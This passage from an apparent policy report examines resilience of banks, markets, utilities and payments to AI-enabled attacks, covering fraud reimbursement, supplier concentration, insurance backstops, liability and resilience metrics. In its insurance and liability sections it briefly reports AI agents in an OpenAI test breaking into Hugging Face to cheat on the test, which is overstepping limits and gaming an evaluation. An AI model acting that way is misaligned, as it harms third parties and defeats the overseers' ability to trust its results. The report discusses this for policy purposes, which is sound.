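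These firms are among the best-funded defenders in the country, so it is discouraging that their weaknesses are so ordinary. The weaknesses are also persistent, as the Bank of England (2023) was already stressing basic security two years earlier. The summary doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness, and individual firms' results under CBEST and TIBER-EU are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how fast banks are improving. Testers are also paid to keep trying until something works, but the tests are still much better evidence than self-assessment. In the same review, firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence above the targets they had set.

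### Fraud by impersonation

Criminals can also deceive a bank's customers instead of attacking its computers. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all AI-generated fakes.

Losses from impersonation are falling in Britain. Criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, made up £576 million of this and rose by 19%. Fake investments drove the rise, with losses up 40% to £221 million. But losses to people posing as the police, bank staff or other organisations fell to £92 million, the lowest since 2020.

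The categories understate AI's contribution, because a deepfake of a celebrity recommending a fund counts as an investment scam. American figures show a similar pattern. In 2025, the FBI counted $893 million of losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Cloned voices of relatives in trouble accounted for just over $5 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The AI total is only about 4% of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime, but it is probably too low, as the FBI says, because many victims never learn AI was involved.

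A bank can limit the damage from fraud mainly by holding a suspicious payment or repaying the victim afterwards. Since October 2024, British banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment by up to a further 72 hours, according to the law firm CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. In that time, the bank can reach the customer, who may have calmed down or talked to a relative.

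Holding payments works only if banks do it rarely. Faster Payments carries roughly five billion payments a year, about half a million of them scams. If screening software caught 80% of the scams and wrongly flagged one genuine payment in a thousand, banks would stop 400,000 scams but delay 5 million genuine payments, more than 12 for each scam stopped. Some of the delayed payments would be wages or house deposits.

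Repayment has been compulsory since the same month. The customer's bank must repay losses up to £85,000, though it can deduct up to £100, and the bank that received the money covers half of the repayment. Banks can refuse customers who were grossly careless, but the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months. Victims got back 88% of the money the rules cover, and banks closed 82% of claims within five working days.

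Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use to collect money. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. The banks' other costs rose by £44 million to £56 million. The biggest falls came at the firms that had the most fraud beforehand, as one would expect if the rules were working. But the rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group.

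Frontier found a fall where UK Finance found a rise, but they count scams at different times. Frontier counts a scam when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case. If someone pays into a fake investment in 2023 but notices only in 2025, and the bank closes the case that year, Frontier counts the scam in 2023 and UK Finance counts it in 2025. UK Finance (2026) objects that counting by payment date gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance fraud may take a long time to notice. Frontier agrees that it can't yet judge the effect on those scams, so its result is good evidence only for scams that victims notice quickly.

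Some criminals have probably moved elsewhere, as hijackers did. The rules don't cover payments abroad, transfers within one bank or most payments to a customer's own cryptocurrency account. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp rises in the first two. Frontier found that victims recovered 65% of all their losses to these scams, covered or not, up from 54%. In summer 2026, the regulator said it planned to consult formally on the policy that December.

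### When trading programs sell together

AI could also disrupt markets when nobody is trying to deceive or attack anyone. Suppose ten investment funds own the same shares, and each fund that sells lowers the price by another half a percentage point. Bad news lowers the price by 3%. If the funds' programs are set to sell at different falls, from 3% for the first to 4% for the second and up to 12% for the tenth, only the first sells and the price stops falling at 3.5%. If all ten programs have learned to sell at 3%, the same news lowers the price by 8%.

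The Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading programs could end up alike because they learned from the same data or because several funds built theirs on one company's model. The danger is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it so far. A fall in prices has already spread quickly with simpler programs. On 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by about 9% and recovered most of that within the hour. Automated traders had passed futures contracts rapidly among themselves as buyers disappeared. The fall in futures ended after the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds.

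Exchanges now use longer pauses too. In the United States, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. The pause gives people time to find out what has happened, correct faulty programs and look for bargains. In the ten-fund example, it would begin before the last funds had finished selling.

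A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse, because traders rush to sell before the market shuts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, prices hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped it that night. The American limits were further apart, and the halts there worked as designed four times in March 2020.

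A trading halt doesn't change what trading programs have learned, so ten similar programs may all go on selling when trading resumes. British and European rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, but one firm's test can't show whether its rivals would sell at the same moment. Regulators need to look for similar behaviour beforehand, for instance by running several firms' programs through the same simulated bad day in the market and comparing their orders.

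### Relying on a few AI suppliers

Banks that use the same supplier's model can also fail together. By late 2024, about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI, according to a survey that Shelby cites. Shelby argues that most rules on AI concern whether a system is fair, safe and well documented, and that a system can meet all three standards and still leave a bank helpless when it stops working. Shelby's five-step method extends the operational resilience rules to AI. Here is how the payday bank might apply it to its fraud-screening model.

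The bank first lists every AI system that its payment service relies on, including any inside products it has bought. It then classifies each by how critical it is and how easily the bank could manage without it. Shelby calls a system "substitutable" if another model could take over, "degradable" if staff or simple rules could do the job less well, and "irreducible" if there is no alternative. The screening model is critical, and the bank scrapped its old rule-based software when the model arrived, so the model falls in the most dangerous of four tiers. If the bank keeps an updated set of simple rules ready, the model moves down a tier.

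The third step is to extend the impact tolerance to wrong answers. An AI model can keep running while its answers get steadily worse, perhaps because criminals have changed their methods or the supplier has changed the model. Suppose the screening model normally catches 80% of scams. Each day, the bank gives it 100 made-up scams and raises the alarm if it catches fewer than 70. Chance alone would set off the alarm a couple of times a year. If the model's true rate fell to 60%, the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day, while a monitor that checks only whether the model is running would miss the drop. The made-up scams may not resemble what criminals try next, so the test could still miss a fall in the model's ability to catch real ones.

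The fourth step is to make sure that the fallback would work. As Shelby puts it, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose a chatbot answers 6,000 customers a day, and the bank has cut its call centre so far that staff can take only 1,000 extra calls a day. The plan to "revert to staff" would leave 5,000 customers without an answer. The bank should test its plan by switching off the chatbot for a day.

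In the last step, the bank considers together all the services it gets from each supplier. One company's model might run the chatbot, read documents from new customers and help the staff write code. Losing any one of these may not be critical, but losing all of them at once could be. The bank should build its systems so that it can change models without rewriting everything, which Shelby considers the most useful thing its engineers can do.

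The method is sensible, but Shelby illustrates it with invented cases and reports no trial at a real bank. A bank may also be unable to examine a model it accesses over the internet. Its plan to switch suppliers could fail if 20 banks have the same second choice, because they would all switch at once and that supplier may not have the capacity. Only a regulator that collects all 20 plans would discover this in advance.

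### Protected copies, offline cards and cash

If a bank loses its entire ledger, another model or data centre will not help unless a clean copy exists. Under an American scheme called Sheltered Harbor, banks copy customers' account data every night in a common format and keep it in a vault cut off from their networks. After a disaster, the bank or a replacement can use the copy to show people their balances and give them some of their money. The copy lacks payments made since it was taken, so a bank might at first let each customer withdraw only a few hundred pounds while staff fill the gaps from other banks' records. If an intruder had been quietly altering balances for weeks, the copies made during that time would contain the false balances too.

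Shops can take some card payments without a connection. The chip and the terminal check each other, the terminal stores the payment, and the shop sends it to the bank when the network returns. Nobody can check the customer's balance until then, so some payments may fail, and someone has to bear the losses. If shops take a million offline payments of £50 and 1% of them fail, the loss is £500,000 on £50 million of groceries and medicine. That is a small cost for a country in an emergency, but a shop may refuse the risk unless it knows beforehand who will cover the losses. In 2025 Sweden's central bank and the payments industry agreed to make offline card payments possible for food, medicine and fuel by July 2026.

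Vixio's *Resilience is Becoming a Core Strategic Imperative for the UK Payments Ecosystem* describes a future in which cards, bank transfers, digital currencies and cash back one another up. Most of these need electricity and a telephone network, so a blackout could stop several at once. Cash is the main exception, as people in Spain and Portugal found in April 2025 when card terminals failed. Cash machines also fail in a blackout, so people need to keep some cash at home. The Dutch central bank advises households to keep €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days.

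Ukraine has the most experience of keeping banks open under attack. When Russia began bombing Ukraine's power grid in 2022, the central bank organised a network of branches with generators and backup communications. The network grew to more than 2,000 branches, and its banks agreed to provide cash and basic services to one another's customers during blackouts. Britain requires large banks to fill serious local gaps in access to cash, but shops can refuse it, so a family's emergency cash is of little use if the only supermarket in town does not take cash.

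## Who must act, and who pays?

A supermarket that keeps a till ready to take cash in a blackout bears the full cost of the till and the staff training. Much of the benefit goes to families who can still buy food, and they pay nothing extra for it. Economists call this an external benefit, and it is the main reason firms spend less on resilience than would be good for society.

### Worth buying for society but not for the firm

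Suppose a water company has a 2% chance each year of an attack that stops its pumps for several days. The attack would cost the company £20 million in repairs and lost income, and everyone else £180 million as factories and schools close and hospitals move patients. Isolating the controllers costs £1 million a year and cuts the chance of such an attack to 0.5%.

| | Loss from an attack | Benefit per year (1.5% of the loss) | Cost per year | Net gain per year |
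|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | £20 million | £0.3 million | £1 million | −£0.7 million |
| Everyone else | £180 million | £2.7 million | 0 | £2.7 million |
| Society | £200 million | £3 million | £1 million | £2 million |

A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn the safeguard down, without being careless or ignorant of the danger.

The split is less extreme in some industries. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. It expected the company to bear more than half of that cost, and suppliers, dealers and local businesses to bear the rest. A water company's share is probably smaller, because its customers can't buy from anyone else and it soon gets their business back.

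Firms can also spend too much on safeguards that only divert attackers to other targets. The case for intervention is therefore strongest for measures that limit damage or protect many organisations at once.

A government can close the £700,000 gap by requiring the safeguard, paying part of its cost, or making the company liable for other people's losses. Insurance can support any of these.

### Legal duties in Europe and Britain

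A legal requirement changes the manager's decision only if ignoring it costs more than £700,000 a year on average. If inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed £7 million. The main European and British laws allow fines above that, but regulators seldom impose the maximum.

| | EU: NIS2 directive | EU: Critical Entities Resilience directive | UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
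|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Organisations in 11 sectors that their government names as critical | Operators of essential services and digital providers, with several additions |
| Main duties | Manage cyber risk, including backups and suppliers' security; report serious incidents | Assess and prepare for floods, sabotage, terrorism and other hazards; report serious incidents | Manage cyber risk; report serious incidents; tell affected customers |
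| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations | Each country decides | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, in the Bill as introduced |

Where a maximum has two figures, the higher one applies.

NIS2 makes an organisation's senior managers approve its security measures, and countries must be able to hold them liable for failures. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the rules.

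Under the Critical Entities Resilience directive, governments had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical organisations. Most duties apply ten months after an organisation is notified, so one named at the deadline may have until June 2027 to comply. It is therefore too early to judge the directive's results.

Britain's cyber security bill is not yet law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that ministers introduced it in November 2025 and the Commons passed it the following June. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would require a full incident report within 72 hours, and would cover incidents that threaten a system's security even if the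 service kept running.

The Bill adds data centres, companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use through smart appliances, and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' computers. Westminster Brief reports a minister's explanation that managed service providers have deep access to their customers' systems. One break-in at a provider can reach hundreds of customers, so the losses to others are especially large compared with the provider's own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment the government tabled in October to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents happen. Later regulations would set out the details.

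Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a Lords committee criticised the Bill's scope as "limited" and wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. The Bill excludes most of the public sector, although a senior government cyber official told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Ministers have no profit motive to underspend, but a department that saves money on backups still passes most of the risk to the people who use its services.

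Ransom payments involve a similar conflict. A hospital that pays gets its files back sooner, but the money funds the gang's next attack on someone else. Business Quarter's *Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (2026) reports that Britain plans to ban such payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. If gangs believe these organisations won't pay, they have less reason to attack them. But a hospital without clean backups would suffer a longer outage for everyone else's benefit, so the ban is much easier to defend if the government first helps hospitals recover without paying.

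### America's voluntary approach

The United States relies more on advice and free help, although it has binding security standards for the high-voltage electricity grid. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to regulate water companies' cyber security by telling states to check it during regular inspections. Three states and two water industry groups sued, a court suspended the order, and the agency withdrew it that October.

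In October 2026 CISA, the federal cyber agency, published a new strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its three parts. Under "Defend", CISA will coordinate national cyber defence, help operators modernise their industrial equipment and lead work on securing new technologies, including superintelligence. Under "Harden", it will turn intelligence into faster alerts and use data on infrastructure to direct resources. "Prevail" covers exercises, emergency communications and advisers in ten regional offices. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the strategy also sets a year-long schedule for reviewing CISA's services.

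CISA has far fewer people to do this work. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the total, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office in 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The agency planned to hire about 300. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could lead to 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. Congress will decide whether to approve the cut.

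Operators have already lost services. In September 2025 the federal government ended 20 years of funding for a threat-sharing centre that served state and local governments, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*. CISA offered those governments its own free scans, assessments and regional advisers instead (CISA, 2025). A year later it ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators, including the Cyber Resilience Review, because of concerns about workload, according to Geller's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Tatyana Bolton of the OT Cyber Coalition told Geller that the agency could no longer provide as much support because of "severe budget cuts".

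A free assessment can find a forgotten modem that costs almost nothing to unplug, though it won't pay for the £1 million safeguard. Small utilities gain most from this help because they can least afford a consultant. If a voluntary system withdraws it, they have no duty to act and little assistance.

The law on sharing warnings has also become less dependable. A company that reports an attack mainly helps others, and its lawyers may worry that the report will lead to a lawsuit. A 2015 law protected companies that shared threat data according to its rules, but it lapsed in October 2025. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025) reported that small utilities with no in-house lawyers then had to work out how to share safely. Congress revived the law that November and in early 2026 extended it until 30 September. Companies need longer than that to build a sharing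 system and agree contracts around it.

### Insurance with the state behind it

An insurer can charge less to a company that has isolated its controllers. In the water example, the company insures only its own £20 million loss, so the fair discount is at most £300,000 and the company still won't buy the safeguard. The discount would be large enough only if the company also had to cover other people's losses.

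Insurers also struggle when one cause can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £10 million loss. If the attacks are independent, claims exceed £50 million in about one year in 2,000. If all 100 firms depend on the same flawed software and fail together, the average yearly loss is still £10 million, but the insurer owes £1 billion in one year in every 100.

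Terrorism created a similar problem, and governments responded by sharing the largest losses. After IRA bombs in London in 1992, the companies that insure other insurers began to withdraw from terrorism cover in Britain. The industry and government set up Pool Re the next year. The insurer that sold a policy pays the first part of a loss. Pool Re pays the next part from accumulated premiums and cover it has bought. If those run out, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays for this guarantee but has never used it.

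The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 splits losses between insurers and the government. An insurer that collected $1 billion in relevant premiums last year and faces $700 million in claims from one attack would pay the first $200 million, which is 20% of its premiums. The government would pay 80% of the remaining $500 million, or $400 million, and the insurer would pay the other $100 million. The government pays only if losses across the industry exceed $200 million, and the scheme covers no losses above $100 billion. The Treasury can later recover money through a surcharge on policyholders. The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Act.

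Neither scheme suits AI-enabled attacks well, because both depend on the attacker's purpose. Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, but not the loss of data alone. The American law requires a violent or dangerous act meant to coerce the public or influence the government. A gang that shuts down a hospital for money would probably fall outside both schemes, and so would AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

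Disputes about who attacked can also delay payment for years. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The parties settled in 2024.

A better scheme for AI would take effect once total losses passed a set threshold, regardless of who caused them or why. It would also have to require basic security from its members, since a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to protect itself. Without such a scheme, governments have to improvise, as Britain did after the Jaguar Land Rover attack. It guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion, although the company had never paid a premium for such protection.

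### Making someone liable

If the water company had to compensate everyone its failure harmed, it would count the full £3 million benefit and buy the safeguard. Having to pay about 26% of other people's losses would be enough to change its decision.

Judges in the United States sometimes use a similar calculation to decide whether a defendant was negligent. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. The safeguard costs £1 million and prevents an expected £3 million of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent.

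Courts rarely make a company pay for all the harm it causes. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, decided in 1972, a contractor carelessly cut the power to an English steelworks for about 14 hours. The court awarded the steelworks the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on batches it could not make while the power was off. American courts also usually reject claims for such purely financial losses. A bakery that closes because its water fails would therefore find it very hard to sue whoever was to blame.

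Bankruptcy also limits liability. If the water company has only £50 million to lose, the safeguard saves it at most £750,000 a year, so the company again declines to buy it.

Governments are considering whether software makers should pay more. New EU rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the maker was careless, but businesses can't use the rules. Britain will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Martin notes that the promise is one bullet point in a 166-page budget document, and that ministers have not said whether they want a right to sue, new duties for software companies or both.

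A California lawsuit may be the first major test of an AI developer's liability for a cyberattack. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The case for holding a developer responsible is unusually strong here because OpenAI ran the agents itself, in a test it had designed, using models whose tendency to refuse such work had been reduced. When a criminal uses a model, the developer can argue that the criminal's decision caused the harm and that another model would have worked just as well. A victory for California would probably encourage developers to contain their own tests better, but it wouldn't settle who pays when a customer uses a model to attack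 a waterworks.

### Pledges and spending

Announcements about resilience funding often combine money that people have received with money that somebody intends to provide.

| Funding | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), first systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | Awarded to 20 projects |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Set aside for research grants |
| US cyber grants to state and local governments | $1 billion over four years from 2022 | Approved by Congress |
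| UK programme for AI cyber defence | £130 million | Announced in October 2026 |
| UK support for small firms' cyber security | £90 million | Announced in December 2026 |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations | Pledged in April 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Pledged in October 2025 |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, set no deadline for spending its $25 billion and did not say how much would go to resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, including AI resilience. Even if it does, resilience could receive a small fraction of the $25 billion. Anthropic's credits are useful to an organisation that can search its code with AI, but they won't pay anyone to install the fixes.

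The £130 million for AI cyber defence is part of a package of more than £600 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Britain also has a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, which comes with no funding. It launched in July 2026 with more than 60 signatories, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. Large companies that already care about security are the most likely to sign, so the pledge probably does least for the operators that most need help.

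AISI has funded researchers through small grants. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a competition in which more than 300 applicants sought up to £200,000 each. Reviewers shortlisted 82, and AISI chose 20. One project, at the Alan Turing Institute, studies how AI-generated disinformation could turn a security incident into public disorder. Another, at the University of Nottingham, is designing ways to investigate AI failures that affect whole systems. The Health and Safety Executive's research centre is working on AI in hazardous industries.

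AISI also has a Societal Resilience Team, which monitors how people and organisations use advanced AI and assesses the risks on the government's behalf. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions such as running energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. Its researchers map where people use AI, including uses that employers have not approved, and study which groups and systems are most vulnerable. They also develop indicators to track these risks and test possible remedies. This work closely resembles the repeated cycle of assessment and response that Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

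Public money suits this kind of research because every bank and water company can use the findings, but none would pay for the study alone. Research only identifies what needs doing, however, and the entire first round of grants would pay for only four years of the water company's safeguard.

### Developers, operators or taxpayers?

If governments do nothing, the people who suffer the losses pay for them. In the water example, hospitals, businesses and households pay £180 million, although they had no say in how the company protected its pumps. People disagree about who should pay instead.

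Operators can arguably prevent ordinary break-ins most cheaply, because they own the equipment and can change its factory-set passwords, which AI developers cannot do. They can also pass the cost on to the people who benefit. The £1 million safeguard would cost each of 200,000 residents £5 a year. Residents of small towns would pay more each, because much of the cost is the same whatever the town's size. In a town of 1,700 people like Braham, Minnesota, even a £50,000 safeguard would cost each resident £29 a year.

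Taxpayers are better placed to help such towns, and to pay for spare transformers or cable ships that a whole country might need. They already pay for defence against hostile states, and a water company didn't choose to become a target of one. But subsidies can reward owners who neglected their equipment for years. Requiring operators to pay part of the cost and meet a minimum standard makes this less likely. Government support can also be withdrawn quickly, as CISA's cuts show.

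The argument for making developers pay is that their products raise everyone's security costs while the developers keep the profits. Kapoor and Narayanan object that toolmakers shouldn't pay for what criminals do with their tools. That objection doesn't apply when a developer's own agents cause the harm, and then the developer should clearly pay. When customers misuse a product, liability makes most sense if the developer could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, for instance by acting on repeated signs that an account was attacking hospitals.

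It may be impossible to tell which model an attacker used, so a levy on all large developers would be easier to collect than damages. A charge of 0.1% on £50 billion of revenue would raise £50 million a year, enough for 50 safeguards like the water company's. But careful developers would pay the same rate as careless ones, and developers outside the country's jurisdiction might pay nothing.

The American nuclear industry offers a way to keep some pressure on each firm. If an accident costs more than a power station's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. AI developers could share the cost of a major attack in the same way. But regulators would first have to decide which attacks count as AI-enabled, and developers would have a strong interest in arguing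 that attacks involving their systems did not.

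## How is the resilience of a system measured?

People who fund a safeguard will want to know how much it improves resilience. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and co-authors, who were studying how communities recover from earthquakes, proposed quantifying resilience by plotting the quality of a service before, during and after a shock. Engineers call this graph a resilience curve, and it is now the most popular way to present the outcome of a disruption to infrastructure, according to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024).

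### The area above the curve

Let Q(t) be the level of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. For an electricity company, this could be the share of normal demand that it is supplying. Bruneau's measure, which *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) applies to share prices, adds up the shortfall from the start of the disruption (t₀) to full recovery (t₁):

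loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

The total loss of service is the area on the graph between the curve and the 100% line. It is measured in percentage-point-hours, where one percentage-point-hour is one percentage point of service missing for one hour.

If service drops at once and then recovers in a straight line, the area between normal and actual service is a triangle, so the loss is half the depth of the fall multiplied by the time to recover. If an attack cuts supply to 40% of normal and repairs take 10 hours, the loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-hours. If another cuts supply to 70% and repairs take 4 hours, the loss is ½ × 30 × 4 = 60 point-hours. The first loss is five times as large because the fall is twice as deep and the recovery takes two and a half times as long.

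Few recoveries follow a straight line, because crews have to find out what is wrong before they can fix it. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes how power engineers replaced the triangle with a trapezoid, which has a flat stretch at the bottom. If supply stays at 40% for six hours and then climbs back over the next four, the loss is 60 × 6 + ½ × 60 × 4 = 480 point-hours. Supply falls as far as before and recovers in the same 10 hours, but the loss is 60% larger. *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid* (2022) measures the flat stretch separately from the climb. This is useful because better diagnosis shortens the flat stretch, while more crews and spare parts make the climb steeper.

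Some engineers prefer to divide the service customers received by the service they would normally have received over the same period. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) uses both this ratio and the area. The ratio is easier to read but easier to manipulate. For the 300-point-hour attack, resilience is 70% if the company counts only the 10 hours of disruption, and 98% if it counts the whole week.

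### Who lost service?

A loss of 300 point-hours could also mean that 3% of customers had no electricity for 100 hours while the rest were unaffected. Many people can manage part of a day without power, but four days is dangerous for someone who relies on a ventilator at home. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which studies disruptions on a metro, sorts the available measures into four kinds: depth, duration, area and the speed of decline or recovery. A company that publishes all four gives a much better picture than one that publishes only the area, though they still don't identify the people affected.

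The area can also lead a company to repair things in the wrong order. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) notes that making the area as small as possible is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of repair times:

w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + …

Here T is the time until a place has power again and w is its weight, normally its share of demand. Suppose one crew has to reconnect a hospital with 1% of demand and a suburb with 20%, and each job takes two hours. If the crew starts with the hospital, the sum is 1 × 2 + 20 × 4 = 82. If it starts with the suburb, the sum is 20 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 44, so a manager who weights places only by demand would reconnect the hospital last. Starting with the hospital gives the lower sum only if the hospital's weight is above 20. Someone has to decide how much the hospital matters, because no formula can supply that weight, and they should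 do so before the blackout.

The result also depends on what Q stands for. For the attack on Braham, Minnesota, a curve of the treatment plant's output would show a severe drop, but a curve of water reaching homes would show a much smaller one, because the town had a storage tank. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) measures the service people receive instead of the condition of the equipment, which seems right for judging harm. The plant's manager still needs the output curve, because the tank would not have lasted through a longer attack.

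Finally, a curve reflects both the severity of the shock and the quality of the response, so a poorly prepared utility that suffers a mild attack may have a better curve than a well-prepared one that suffers a severe attack. Comparing the two fairly would require several events of known severity, but serious attacks on any one utility are rare.

### Times to detect, contain and recover

Security teams collect more data because they deal with small incidents all the time. They usually track how long it takes to detect an intrusion, contain it and recover from it. Suppose an intruder enters a water company's office network at midnight. Monitoring software raises an alarm at 6 a.m., staff cut the intruder off from the rest of the network at 8 a.m., and normal work resumes at 8 p.m. Detection took six hours, containment two and recovery twelve. Microsoft watched one group gain privileged access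 to cloud systems within three hours, so against that group the company would do best to shorten its detection time.

A company can measure time to detect only for the intruders it finds. If a better monitoring tool uncovers someone who has been in the network for three years, the average gets worse even though the company has become safer. Quick detection of many minor incidents can also hide slow detection of a serious one. If a team finds nine harmless infections within an hour each and one serious intruder after 200 days, its average is about 20 days. If it finds another 90 harmless infections just as quickly, the average drops to about two days, even though the serious intruder still went undetected for 200 days.

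The best-known industry figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. In the break-ins it investigated, the median time before discovery fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Defenders have probably improved, but the mix of attacks has changed too. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment, and in 2024 the median was five days when the attacker revealed the break-in.

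A team can shorten its time to contain by declaring an intrusion contained after locking one stolen account, while the intruder still holds another. It can also disconnect everything at the first alarm, which stops the service along with the intruder. Managers should therefore read time to contain alongside the resilience curve, where the damage would appear.

Recovery times depend on what counts as recovered. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, customers had power again within six hours, but manual operation continued for months. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article from the equipment maker Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes that AI can take to exploit a flaw with the months that utilities take to recover. This compares one step of an attack with the whole of a repair, and Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in the warning because it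 sells to utilities.

Red teams, testers who imitate attackers, avoid part of the detection problem because they know exactly when they got in. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes two such tests, run by CISA, with very different outcomes. The agency blamed failures to spot and repel attacks on teams that work in isolation, too many separate technologies and poor visibility of cloud systems. A company's average detection time would not have revealed these causes.

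### Minutes without power

Electricity regulators rely on an older statistic, the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI):

SAIDI = total customer-minutes of interruption ÷ number of customers served

If a company has 200,000 customers and 20,000 of them lose power for three hours, the total is 3.6 million customer-minutes and the index is 18 minutes. The index would also be 18 minutes if 200 customers lost power for 300 hours. A hospital usually counts as one customer, the same as a holiday cottage.

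The index is useful for comparing ordinary maintenance from year to year, because every company has many small faults. But American utilities usually also report it without "major event days", on which interruptions far exceed the recent norm. Excluding these days keeps one hurricane from obscuring a company's everyday performance, but it also removes the days that matter for resilience. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer had about 11 hours of interruptions in 2024, but only about two hours without the major events. A utility that prefers the second figure has an incentive to have bad days classified as major events. It can also improve either figure by spending on dense suburbs, where each repair reconnects many people, and neglecting remote villages.

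Measures of a system's performance can also look good while the risk to it grows. Robb (2026), in *Testimony of James B. Robb*, told Congress that the risk of long disruptions in North America is rising even though many operational measures of the grid look strong. Robb heads the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the high-voltage grid, and he thinks the main problem is that demand is growing faster than supply. Counts of past interruptions give no warning of a future shortage or of an intruder who has not yet acted.

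### A matrix of abilities

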